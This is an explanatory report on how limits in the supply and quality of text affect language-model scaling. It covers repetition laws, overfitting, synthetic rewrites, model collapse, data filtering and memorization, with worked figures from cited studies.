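Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because it started small, but that advantage is disappearing. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%, but when it takes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. According to xAI, Grok 4 already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in July 2025. At that point, a developer can increase reinforcement learning only about as fast as it adds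 chips, unless it finds ways for the model to learn more from each attempt.

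## What happens when computing power outgrows the supply of text

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If developers divide that growth evenly between parameters and text, as the corrected three-term law implies they should, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by only 3% a year. At some point developers will have more compute than they can use on new text, and the value of further chips will depend on how much more a model can learn from text it has already seen.

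### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; heavily revised in 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much text the indexed web holds. It starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. A typical page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. With the uncertainty in each figure included, the central estimate is 510 trillion, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

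They then made two adjustments. Because much of the web is junk, they judged that developers could use only 10–40% of it (after removing duplicates) without making their models worse. They also counted training on the same text more than once as up to a fivefold increase in the supply. The resulting "effective stock" is about 400 trillion tokens, or about 300 trillion in Villalobos and colleagues' 2024 summary of the work.

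At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run would use the whole effective stock of text at about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to happen between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, or a year earlier if developers use much more text per parameter. They had originally forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026 (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI attributes the change to findings that carefully filtered web text and repeated text were both more useful than expected. The forecast's date deserves little weight, since two years of research moved it this far.

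Training compute has grown on schedule so far. Grok 4 used about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations for pretraining in July 2025, and if compute keeps growing fivefold each year, a run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ in late 2028. But the effective stock counts repeated use of the same text. Without repeats, there are only 50 to 200 trillion tokens of usable text. A single pass through 100 trillion tokens suits a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which the same growth rate would reach around the start of 2027. By this rough arithmetic, the largest developers are about to run short of fresh public text, if they haven't already.

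Paying people to write more would not help much. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Images and video on the web are equivalent to perhaps 1,650 trillion tokens, though how much a model can learn about language from them is uncertain. Private messages contain still more text, but using them would compromise privacy. The remaining option is to try to get more out of the available text by repeating it, paraphrasing it, having a model generate new text, training one model on another's outputs, or changing the training method so that the model memorizes less.

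### What a repeated token is worth

Repetition is the simplest option. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for its value, which Lovelace and colleagues restate as

effective data = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))].

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them after the first, and R\* is a constant fitted to experiments. The first repeats are worth almost as much as new text, and later ones add less and less. Repetition can never make the text worth more than U × (1 + R\*) unique tokens. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to their own training runs and got R\* = 7.75. With that value, four passes through the same text are worth as much as one pass through 3.5 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth 7.6 times as much, and the limit is 8.75 times.

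One constant for all models and all amounts of text is too simple, according to Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma-3, a public collection of text. They added up to 120 billion "derived" tokens, which were either repeats or paraphrases written by a small language model. Their law changes only the data term of the three-term law:

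L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β.

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of derived ones. The coefficient η is the worth of a derived token, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as new). It follows the same saturating curve as before,

η = (R\*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R\*)), with r = D′/D,

but R\* now varies with the corpus and the model:

R\* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ.

For repetition, the fitted values are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, R\* is about 4.0. With four passes, r is 3 and η is 4.0/3 × (1 − e^(−3/4.0)) ≈ 0.70, so the 36 billion repeated tokens are worth about 25 billion new ones. The model has processed 48 billion tokens, but the effective data is 37 billion. Under the fitted law, the three extra passes lower the loss by about 0.27, compared with 0.31 for the same amount of new text and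 about 0.34 for endless repetition.

The same calculation for other models, always at 20 tokens per parameter, gives the maximum each kind of derived text could achieve, as a multiple of the fresh text.

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Limit with repetition | Limit with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 million | 14.6 times | 36 times |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 5.0 times | 1.7 times |
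| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.5 times | 1.03 times |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 times | 1.00 times |

The last two rows and the 36 are extrapolations, because each document had at most 16 paraphrases. If the extrapolations are right, DeepMind could never have gained more from repeating Chinchilla's text than from having 1.6 times as much text. Qin and colleagues conclude that the common practice of making about four passes over the text suits only models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should be trained with fewer passes.

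The law divides training into three regimes according to what would lower the loss:

- **Compute-bound:** more passes or paraphrases still help.
- **Data-bound:** derived text has reached its limit, and only fresh text helps.
- **Model-bound:** the model has learned about as much as it can hold, and only more parameters help.

The 600-million-parameter model above gets 90% of the possible benefit from about nine extra passes over its text. After that, it is in practice limited by data, and more chips help little unless the developer also changes the model or finds more text. The range in which computing power is the limit shrinks as models and corpora grow together.

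It is unclear how far such a law can be extrapolated. Qin and colleagues fitted it to their two smallest models and predicted the losses of the others, with a typical error of about 8%. At these losses, that is about 0.2, nearly as large as the whole benefit of four passes in the example. The fit to all the models is about twice as accurate, but a 70-billion-parameter model is more than a hundred times larger than any of them.

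### When repetition does harm

In both of these formulas, an extra pass can fail to help but never makes the model worse. Real models do get worse after enough passes, because they start to memorize the wording of their training text. Their loss on that text keeps falling while their loss on unseen text rises, which is called overfitting. Kim and colleagues saw it in models of 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens, and they point out that Muennighoff and colleagues had dropped most of their overfitted runs before fitting their formula.

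Lovelace and colleagues treat a repeated token as useful and harmful at once. They count repeats as if they were fresh in the data term, then add a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ.

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes R and the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of unique text. The law was fitted to models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The fitted exponent δ is about 1.7, so each extra pass increases the penalty by more than the last. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the fitted constants give the following:

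| Passes | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 0.810 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 |
| 12 | 0.486 | 0.288 | 0.774 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 |

Eight passes are the best of these, and the loss is 0.2 higher with sixteen. With a billion parameters and the same text, three or four passes are best.

A law can fit old training runs well and still lead to poor choices for new ones, so Lovelace and colleagues tested the law on new runs. They fixed the amount of unique text and compute, used three different laws to calculate the best model size and number of passes through the text, and trained a model for each law. The table shows the models' perplexities on unseen text, where lower is better.

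| Unique tokens, compute | Original three-term law | Muennighoff's law | Lovelace's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 25.31 (280M, 12 passes) | 23.91 (500M, 7 passes) | 22.90 (700M, 5 passes) |
| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.95 (390M, 8 passes) | 18.65 (550M, 6 passes) | 18.48 (700M, 5 passes) |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20.44 (700M, 10 passes) | 19.34 (950M, 7 passes) | 17.73 (2.2B, 3 passes) |

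In the last row, the model with 2.2 billion parameters has a loss about 0.14 lower than the model chosen using the original law, for the same compute. The column for the original law matters more for a forecast based on hardware. In that column, doubling the compute with 500 million unique tokens raised the perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44. The extra compute made the model worse because a developer following that law would have used much of it to repeat the same data more times.

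Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded the opposite from their own data, that developers short of text should prefer smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced this to the constants in the 2023 study's basic three-term law, which came from DeepMind's runs. With those constants, the law explains only 71% of the variation in loss across the study's own single-pass runs. Refitting the constants to those runs raises this to 99% and makes even Muennighoff's formula favour larger models and fewer passes.

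Developers can also reduce the penalty itself, usually with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up, which favours patterns that occur in many documents over the wording of a single page. Raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70%. The stronger setting makes the loss slightly worse in a single pass over fresh text, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute. With 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, the stronger setting lowered the best perplexity from 18.16 to 16.63.

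### Do the two laws conflict?

Qin and colleagues conclude that using more compute on a fixed corpus helps less as models grow, while Lovelace and colleagues advise developers with a fixed corpus to use the compute for larger models. The two studies mostly address different questions. Qin and colleagues hold the model fixed and ask what more passes over the corpus would add. Lovelace and colleagues also vary model size, and find that a larger model is a better use of compute than a tenth pass. A developer could act on both findings by training a bigger model with fewer passes.

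A closer look at Qin's formula removes more of the conflict. It can be rearranged as

R\* = K × D^ρ × N^(σ − ρ),

and for repetition σ − ρ is 0.01, practically zero. With the corpus held fixed, the size of the model therefore makes almost no difference to what repetition is worth. The limits in the table fell from 14.6 to 1.6 because the corpora in it grew along with the models. What Qin and colleagues really measured for repetition, on this reading, is that large corpora gain less from it than small ones. The error ranges on both exponents are wide, though, and they cite a theoretical analysis of a much simpler kind of model in which larger datasets can be repeated more.

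The two laws still differ in shape, since loss can rise with more passes in Lovelace's law but not in Qin's. Weight decay probably explains most of this difference. Qin and colleagues tuned it, trying values up to 1.6, whereas Lovelace and colleagues kept it at 0.1 for their main experiments. At that setting, Muennighoff's saturating curve explained only 58% of the variation among their repeated runs. At 1.0 it explained 95%, compared with over 99% for Lovelace's law. A well-tuned model overfits much less, so a curve that leaves out overfitting describes it fairly well.

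Both laws keep the parameter term separate from the data term, and that assumption looks wrong when text is scarce. In Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, the gap in loss between models trained on 100 million and 400 million unique tokens widened as the models grew. The original three-term law implies the same gap at every size. The team's alternative, SoftQ, puts the two shortages inside a single power, a little like the 2020 law from OpenAI:

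L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ).

Here ρ sets how abruptly the scarcer resource comes to determine the loss. When fitted to the smaller corpora, SoftQ predicted the losses on the largest one with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the three-term law. A large model therefore gains more from extra text than a small one. So when text is scarce, parameters and text are complements, and the amount of text limits how much adding parameters alone can help.

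The law in *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) implies an even stricter limit. It includes an overfitting term that grows with the model and does not depend on training length, so each fixed corpus has a best model size, and larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. The law predicted held-out results better than its rivals in 16 of 18 comparisons, including tests on images and physics simulations. When Bryant and Liu added a price for text, raising that price shifted the cheapest way to a good model towards smaller corpora and more passes. But the law's constants hold for one training recipe at a time, and the best recipe changes with model size.

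All of these experiments are small. Qin's largest model has 600 million parameters and Xu's has 1.4 billion. Lovelace and colleagues tested their advice on models of up to 5 billion parameters, but with no more than 500 million unique tokens, and a leading developer's corpus is tens of thousands of times larger. The direction of the advice seems reliable, but how many passes a frontier model should make over its data is unknown outside the laboratories that train such models.

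### Better use of the same text

Kim and colleagues took scarcity to its extreme by asking for the lowest loss a developer could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Under the standard recipe, more parameters soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes tuned together for each size, the loss fell steadily:

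L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions.

This contradicts the idea of a best model size, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters, but it leaves little room for larger models to improve. The model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the floor, so even an infinitely large one would gain no more than that.

The team got better results by using the same computing power to train several models of 300 million parameters on the same text, starting each from different random numbers, and averaging their predictions. Three of them together beat the 3.43 that an infinitely large single model would reach, and after tuning, the estimated limit for a very large group was 3.27. The likely reason is that each model learns some of the useful patterns in the text and misses others, so the group covers more of them than any single model. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much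 text to match the estimated limit for a very large group of larger models.

Running many models for every answer would take a lot of computing power, but distillation can transfer the group's knowledge to a single new model. A student model with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the benefit of an eight-model group. Even a student trained from one teacher of its own size outperformed that teacher. In a test closer to commercial practice, the team trained existing models further on mathematical text. A group trained several times on the same 4 billion tokens outperformed ordinary training on 73 billion.

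Xu and colleagues found a smaller gain on top of the one from strong weight decay. Alongside ordinary training, they had the model predict the next word in text with random words hidden, so that it couldn't rely on memorized wording. The loss of their largest model fell from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

If a fivefold gain held for frontier models, which is far from certain, it would cover about two years of growth in the demand for text. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with larger corpora, based on extrapolated scaling laws, but a 200-million-token corpus leaves far more room for improvement than one of 30 trillion tokens. Part of the gain may also overlap with the repetition that Villalobos and colleagues had already counted.

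### Text written by models

Qin's results make paraphrasing look hopeless for large models. Three months later, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, found otherwise. They had a model rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations, and varied the share of rewrites in the training text. Their law charges for the work of rewriting:

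total compute = 6ND + 4N_r × share × D,

where N_r is the number of parameters of the rewriting model. It reads the original and writes the new version, at two operations per parameter per token for each. For their largest model, with 22 billion parameters and a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, this added less than 2% to the cost of training. For a small model the same rewriter would be a major expense, which is one reason the best share of rewrites grew with the budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²².

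The law, fitted to much smaller runs, predicted the loss of the 22-billion-parameter model to within about 1%. On a varied collection of text, the model trained with 32% rewrites needed 0.983 bits to encode each byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on the same amount of natural text alone. Qin's law cannot produce this result because it counts a derived token as at most one fresh token, so replacing fresh text with rewrites could never lower the loss.

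The formula leaves out knowledge from elsewhere. The rewriter had learned from 11 trillion tokens, with much more mathematics and code than the web pages it was rewriting, and some of that knowledge evidently got into the rewrites. About a third of the average improvement came from one of the 16 sources, which consisted of code. There was no improvement on ordinary web text from the C4 collection. Much of the gain was therefore distillation from another model.

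Roberts and colleagues ran a second experiment that rules most of this out. They limited themselves to 5 billion natural tokens, trained a rewriter on them, and then trained a model of the same size on a mixture of the natural text and the rewrites. (The rewriter was also given 1,000 examples from a stronger model to show what a rewrite should look like.) At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the mixture beat the best result from natural text alone. For the largest model, natural text alone gave worse results after about three passes, while the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at a training budget of three passes to 71% at 24. Since the rewrites added hardly any new information, they probably helped in the same way as weight decay or hidden words do. Training on the same facts in different wording makes the model less likely to memorize the sentences.

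### Model collapse

Model collapse is the main objection to the idea that models could keep learning from their own rewrites indefinitely. Villalobos and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shumailov and colleagues, in which models trained repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models lost information about the original human text and produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic writing.

Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes the thousand words its successor is trained on. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. Larger samples slow this loss, but there are always rarer words, facts and phrases to lose, and training only on model output doesn't restore them.

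The loss of rare things depends on each generation's outputs replacing the human text, and several of the studies that Villalobos and colleagues review found that mixing human text back in reduces the damage. Where a program can check the outputs, as in mathematics and programming, developers can also discard the wrong ones so that each round adds correct examples. No such check exists for ordinary prose, and other studies in the review found that repeated training on synthetic text brought diminishing or even negative returns.

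Roberts's results are consistent with this. On varied text, a model trained only on rewrites scored 1.052, much worse than the 0.983 of a model trained on the mixture and barely better than one trained only on natural text. The rewrites contained errors, including arithmetic mistakes, invented details and a table about bacteria that contradicted its source. Yet the model trained on the mixture with 32% rewrites beat the rewriter on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, so the rewriter's quality did not set an upper limit on the model's. However, every rewrite started from a human document, and the experiment covered only one generation.

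The risk of collapse therefore gives little reason to expect progress to stop, but it does make human text more valuable. Collapse may also become harder to avoid without deliberate effort. In 2024 OpenAI's models alone were reportedly writing about 100 billion words a day, roughly 36 trillion a year, and some of that text ends up on web pages that developers collect. To keep it out of their natural corpus, Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023.

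## How data quality changes what a model learns from the same amount of text

A developer short of new text can also try to help a model learn more from each token by choosing the text more carefully. The three-term scaling law doesn't account for this choice because it treats all tokens equally, whether they come from spam or a physics textbook. In controlled experiments, models trained on filtered web text matched the test scores of models trained on unfiltered text while using between a fifth and a half of the compute. But a filter that suits a small model removes text that a large one could use.

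### What "quality" means

People who prepare training data use "quality" to mean several different things. Text can be noisy (garbled characters, leftover menus, random strings), full of duplicates, or narrow in its coverage of subjects and styles. It can also be clean, free of duplicates and varied but useless for the task. Improving one of these properties often damages another. For example, deleting every odd-looking page reduces noise but also removes dialect, verse and pages about obscure hobbies.

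Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, question whether anyone can rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article without first deciding what the model is for. Good filters also rank text differently. When three of them each picked the best 10% of the same web text, they had only 19% of their picks in common. Two of the three agreed on just 32% of documents, yet the models trained on their picks had almost the same test scores. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also conclude in their survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, that the best subset depends on the task and the budget.

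*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of data quality that needs no human judgement. Text A is better than text B if a model trained on A predicts B more accurately than a model trained on B itself. This can only happen because training is imperfect and some text is easier to learn from. When the researchers made text worse by shuffling the tokens in some documents, the rankings under this definition were mostly as expected. They did not match the rankings of a standard quality classifier, so the classifier seems to measure something narrower, such as style or subject.

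### From web page to training text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first step is extraction, which separates the text of a page from its menus, adverts and layout code. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extraction programs on the same pages and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters, only 39% passed with more than one program. Keeping the pages that passed with any of the programs yielded up to 71% more tokens without lowering scores on standard tests. On questions about tables, a model trained on one program's output scored 11.9, while a model trained on the output of another, which tends to delete tables, scored 1.6. *Dripper* (2025) compared training sets of about 63 billion tokens that differed only in extraction. The set extracted by a small language model gave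 the best average score over 13 tests.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of web documents left after each step of cleaning and deduplication.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rules against spam, adult sites, odd lengths, excess symbols and languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
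| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

To find near copies, the software computes a short fingerprint of each document from its overlapping snippets, so that similar documents get similar fingerprints. The last step, which mostly deletes text within documents, such as headers and footers, removed 14% of all bytes. The developers knew that pages with many copies tend to be slightly better than average, but they deleted the copies so that they could choose which text to repeat.

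A classifier then scores what is left. Nait Saada and colleagues describe the usual method:

1. Developers collect a small set of documents they consider good, such as clear answers to questions, and a random sample of web pages.
2. Software turns each document into a list of numbers that reflects its content.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart.
4. The classifier scores every web page by how likely it is to belong to the good set, and developers keep the top few per cent.

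The classifier scores a page by the ratio of how common that kind of page is in the good set to how common it is on the web, so the pages it selects do not closely resemble the good set. Suppose one kind of document makes up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web, and another makes up 10% of the good set and 5% of the web. The ratios are 10 and 2, so the classifier scores the first kind higher, although the second is more common in the good set. With stricter filtering, models with 350 million parameters usually did better on a science test but often predicted the good set itself less well. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by removing bad text.

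Developers also decide how much to take from each source. Web pages provide 87% of the tokens in the *Olmo 3* pool but only 76% of the final mix of about 6 trillion. Code grows from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion and mathematical web pages from 34 billion to 152 billion, so the model trains on the code about three times and the mathematical pages about four and a half times. In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026), a small model learned faster from a mixture of two sources than from either alone only if their word frequencies differed enough.

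Models often train on the best text last, in a stage called mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as further training on a smaller and better mixture while the learning rate falls. For the earlier OLMo 2 models, the high-quality part of that mixture had about 833 billion tokens, 90% of them strictly filtered web text, with a separate set for mathematics. The Olmo developers keep small but valuable sources for this stage because they would have little effect among trillions of other tokens. They also keep practice questions and answers until then, because these raise test scores so much that using them earlier would distort comparisons between other sources.

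### A scaling law with a term for quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add quality to the data term of the three-term law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ).

The researchers controlled Q by damaging the text themselves, with Q = 1 meaning clean text. For language modelling, they trained a model of about 100 million parameters on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text. In a chosen share of the passages, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. Q is the share of passages left intact, so at Q = 0.5 about a quarter of all tokens are wrong. For translation, they used up to 2 million pairs of English and German sentences and blanked out half the tokens in the damaged pairs. For each task, they ran every combination of three data sizes and seven noise levels three times, for a total of 63 runs.

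| Task | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 |

Two training sets give the same loss if D^β Q^γ is the same for both, where D is the number of tokens and Q is their quality. Raising quality from Q₁ to Q₂ therefore lowers loss as much as multiplying the number of tokens by (Q₂/Q₁)^(γ/β). Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens at Q = 0.75 and raises Q to 0.9 by repairing passages. For language modelling, this is equivalent to multiplying the number of tokens by 1.2^1.01 ≈ 1.20, or adding about 200 million tokens of the original quality. For translation, the multiplier is 1.2^0.69 ≈ 1.13, equivalent to about 130 million extra tokens.

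The paper uses γ both for the exponent in the law above and for the exponent on the effective number of tokens, which in that law is γ/β. The theoretical values of 1 or more are for the second exponent, but Subramanyam and colleagues compare them with their fitted value for the first, 0.4, and infer that language models tolerate noise better than theory suggests. For language modelling, γ/β is 1.01, almost exactly what the simplest theory predicts, and tolerance is unusually high only for translation.

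An exponent of 1 means that a damaged passage is worth practically nothing. If the developer deletes the damaged quarter of the text instead of repairing it, 750 million clean tokens remain. Under the law, the original billion tokens were worth 747 million clean ones, so the deletion barely changes the loss but saves a quarter of the compute. Filters delete text instead of repairing it, so on this account their benefit is that training takes less compute.

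We can also check the law against the published losses. The table compares the losses for clean text and for text at Q = 0.5, each averaged over the three repeats.

| Training tokens | Loss, clean | Loss, Q = 0.5 | Measured rise | Rise by the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.403 | 4.701 | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| 1 billion | 3.824 | 3.953 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| 10 billion | 3.582 | 3.669 | 0.087 | 0.050 |

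With 10 billion tokens, noise did 1.7 times as much damage as the law predicts. Perhaps a small model has to use some of its parameters on the noise, and more text doesn't free them. The team used only one model size per task, so the experiments can't separate this effect from the damage the law predicts, or show how far better text makes up for a smaller model.

Random tokens poorly represent the text that filters remove from the web. A hotel's booking page is grammatical and mostly true, but a model has already seen thousands like it. Nobody can measure Q directly from such a page. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest adding up several indicators of poor quality, with weights based on importance or trial runs, which reintroduces human judgement.

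### How much compute better text saves

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that fix the model and the compute and change only the data. DataComp-LM (2024) made this kind of comparison common. Its best filter was a simple classifier that favoured text resembling Reddit explanations and answers to instructions, and it beat more elaborate methods, including scoring by a large language model. FineWeb-Edu (2024) selects educational pages, while the phi models (2023) learned partly from synthetic text of "textbook quality". The phi results don't separate the effect of data quality from the effect of learning from a stronger model.

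Mizrahi and colleagues made the largest recent comparison, using more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. Their filter ranks web pages by similarity to practice questions from ten standard tests. Models trained on the filtered text reached the same average score on those tests with 4.7 times less compute than models trained on unfiltered text. They also needed 1.8 times less compute than models trained with the DataComp-LM filter on one collection of web text, and 2.5 times less on another. These figures imply that the DataComp-LM filter reduced the compute needed, compared with no filter, by a factor of about 2.6 on the first collection and 1.9 on the second.

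A factor of 4.7 is about equal to one year of growth in training compute, but a developer can gain it only once. It is also not far from Byrnes's guess that better text contributed a factor of 8 to the savings since GPT-2. The "no filter" text had already gone through basic cleaning, so the whole pipeline saves more than a factor of 4.7.

The saving ranges from 10.4 times on easy science questions to 1.8 times on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that knowledge is concentrated in particular pages, which a filter can find, while language skills are spread over nearly all text. In a larger run, with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the DataComp-LM filter raised the score on the MMLU exam questions from 54.6% to 63.1% but made no difference on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

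### Why the best filter depends on the budget

In experiments on models that link images with text, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that the best data filter depends on the compute budget. For example, if a filter keeps the best 1 billion tokens out of 10 billion, a training run of 1 billion tokens should use only those. But a run of 50 billion tokens would have to repeat them 50 times, and by then the model would learn more from new text of middling quality.

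Mizrahi and colleagues found the same pattern in language models that saw each token only once, so repetition can't be the only reason. Keeping the top 3% of tokens worked best at 10²⁰ operations and the top 10% at around 10²². By extrapolation, the top 30% would be best at 10²³. Their fitted rule for the percentage to keep is

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25.

This reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, fewer than Grok 4 used for pretraining. The rule is unreliable when extrapolated that far. It also assumes that developers enlarge the model as they add text. When the team trained a fixed-size model for longer, the best filter loosened much more slowly.

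Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether developers could skip even the basic cleaning. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text and compared five filters with no filter, training models of different sizes for as many passes as helped. Models with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do as well on the raw text as on the text from four of the five filters, but models with 330 million or more eventually did better on the raw text than on any of the filtered versions. This is partly because filtering left less text to learn from, with the strictest filter leaving only about 14 million tokens to repeat.

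Mohri and colleagues then added junk text to the training data. Documents made of random strings did little harm to large models. Real documents with their words in random order helped. A model with 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when the team added several times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". The team suspects that a large model can process bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest, while a small one has no room for this. They proved a version of the idea for a very simple linear model.

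For the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023, they estimate that raw text would overtake text with basic cleaning at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4 and five times Epoch AI's central forecast for the largest run possible by 2030. The largest sample behind the estimate had only 10 billion tokens, so the true figure could be very different. The two studies are compatible because "no filter" in Mizrahi's experiments still includes basic cleaning. Together, they suggest that developers with growing budgets should first relax the quality classifier and keep the basic cleaning for much longer.

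*Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) reports evidence to the contrary from already trained models that continued training in a language they had seen little of. The larger model did better with 20 billion tokens of educational text than with 100 billion unfiltered tokens, while the smaller model did slightly worse with the educational text. Continued training may be a special case, but the result is a reason not to assume that larger models always do better with looser filters.

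More compute also can't correct falsehoods in the training text. A model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. Mohri and colleagues looked for such errors in web pages related to four exam subjects and found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it. But their text contains little AI writing, and newer crawls contain more.

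### What strict filtering loses

A strict quality filter leaves less text, so a developer has to repeat it during training. Sedova, Seto and colleagues mixed high-scoring web text with ordinary web text and varied the score cutoff in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). The top 5% gave the lowest loss until about 5 billion training tokens, when the top 10% overtook it. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

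*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two data recipes for a model with 850 million parameters. One repeated the best 5% of the text about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The two models did equally well at first, but the one with more repetition finished with the higher loss. The team then fitted a law in which the amount of information in text depends on its quality, and each repeat adds less information. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the best recipe found took half the tokens from the top 5% and nearly all the rest from the next 15%, so at this scale it was still better to repeat high-quality text many times than to use much text of lower quality.

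Filtering can also narrow what a model knows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that when text was filtered to make models worse at a chosen subject, their loss on that subject fell more slowly with compute. If a developer removed a subject by accident, the model would therefore fall further behind one trained on unfiltered text as compute grew. Mizrahi and colleagues found that a model scored 53% on MMLU when they selected its training text to match that test, but 26%, barely better than guessing, when they selected text to match a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

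This is a reason to doubt the largest savings. The model whose training text was matched to the ten standard tests averaged 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for the model trained on text chosen by the DataComp-LM filter. On 39 other tests, the first model scored 44.2% and the DataComp-LM model scored 46.3%. A model whose text was matched to those 39 tests scored 65.0% on the standard ten, only 0.2 points above the DataComp-LM model. A quality filter therefore probably reduces the compute needed for general ability by a factor closer to two or three than to five. Even that may be an overestimate, because the DataComp-LM team chose the examples for its classifier by testing candidates on benchmarks.

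## How privacy protection limits and opens up training data

A developer who has filtered the public web and trained on it repeatedly can still look for text that was never public, such as medical records, company files and private messages. Privacy protection makes training less efficient, because the best-understood method adds random noise to everything a model learns. But hospitals, banks and phone users who would refuse to hand over their records might agree to training that can't expose them. Researchers have measured the loss of efficiency fairly well, while the additional data is still mostly hypothetical.

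### How much text models memorize

A model has memorized a passage if it gives the exact wording a much higher probability than similar text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* using OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text, and it reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of them. For passages from entries dated after its training text ends, the rate was about 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable wording.

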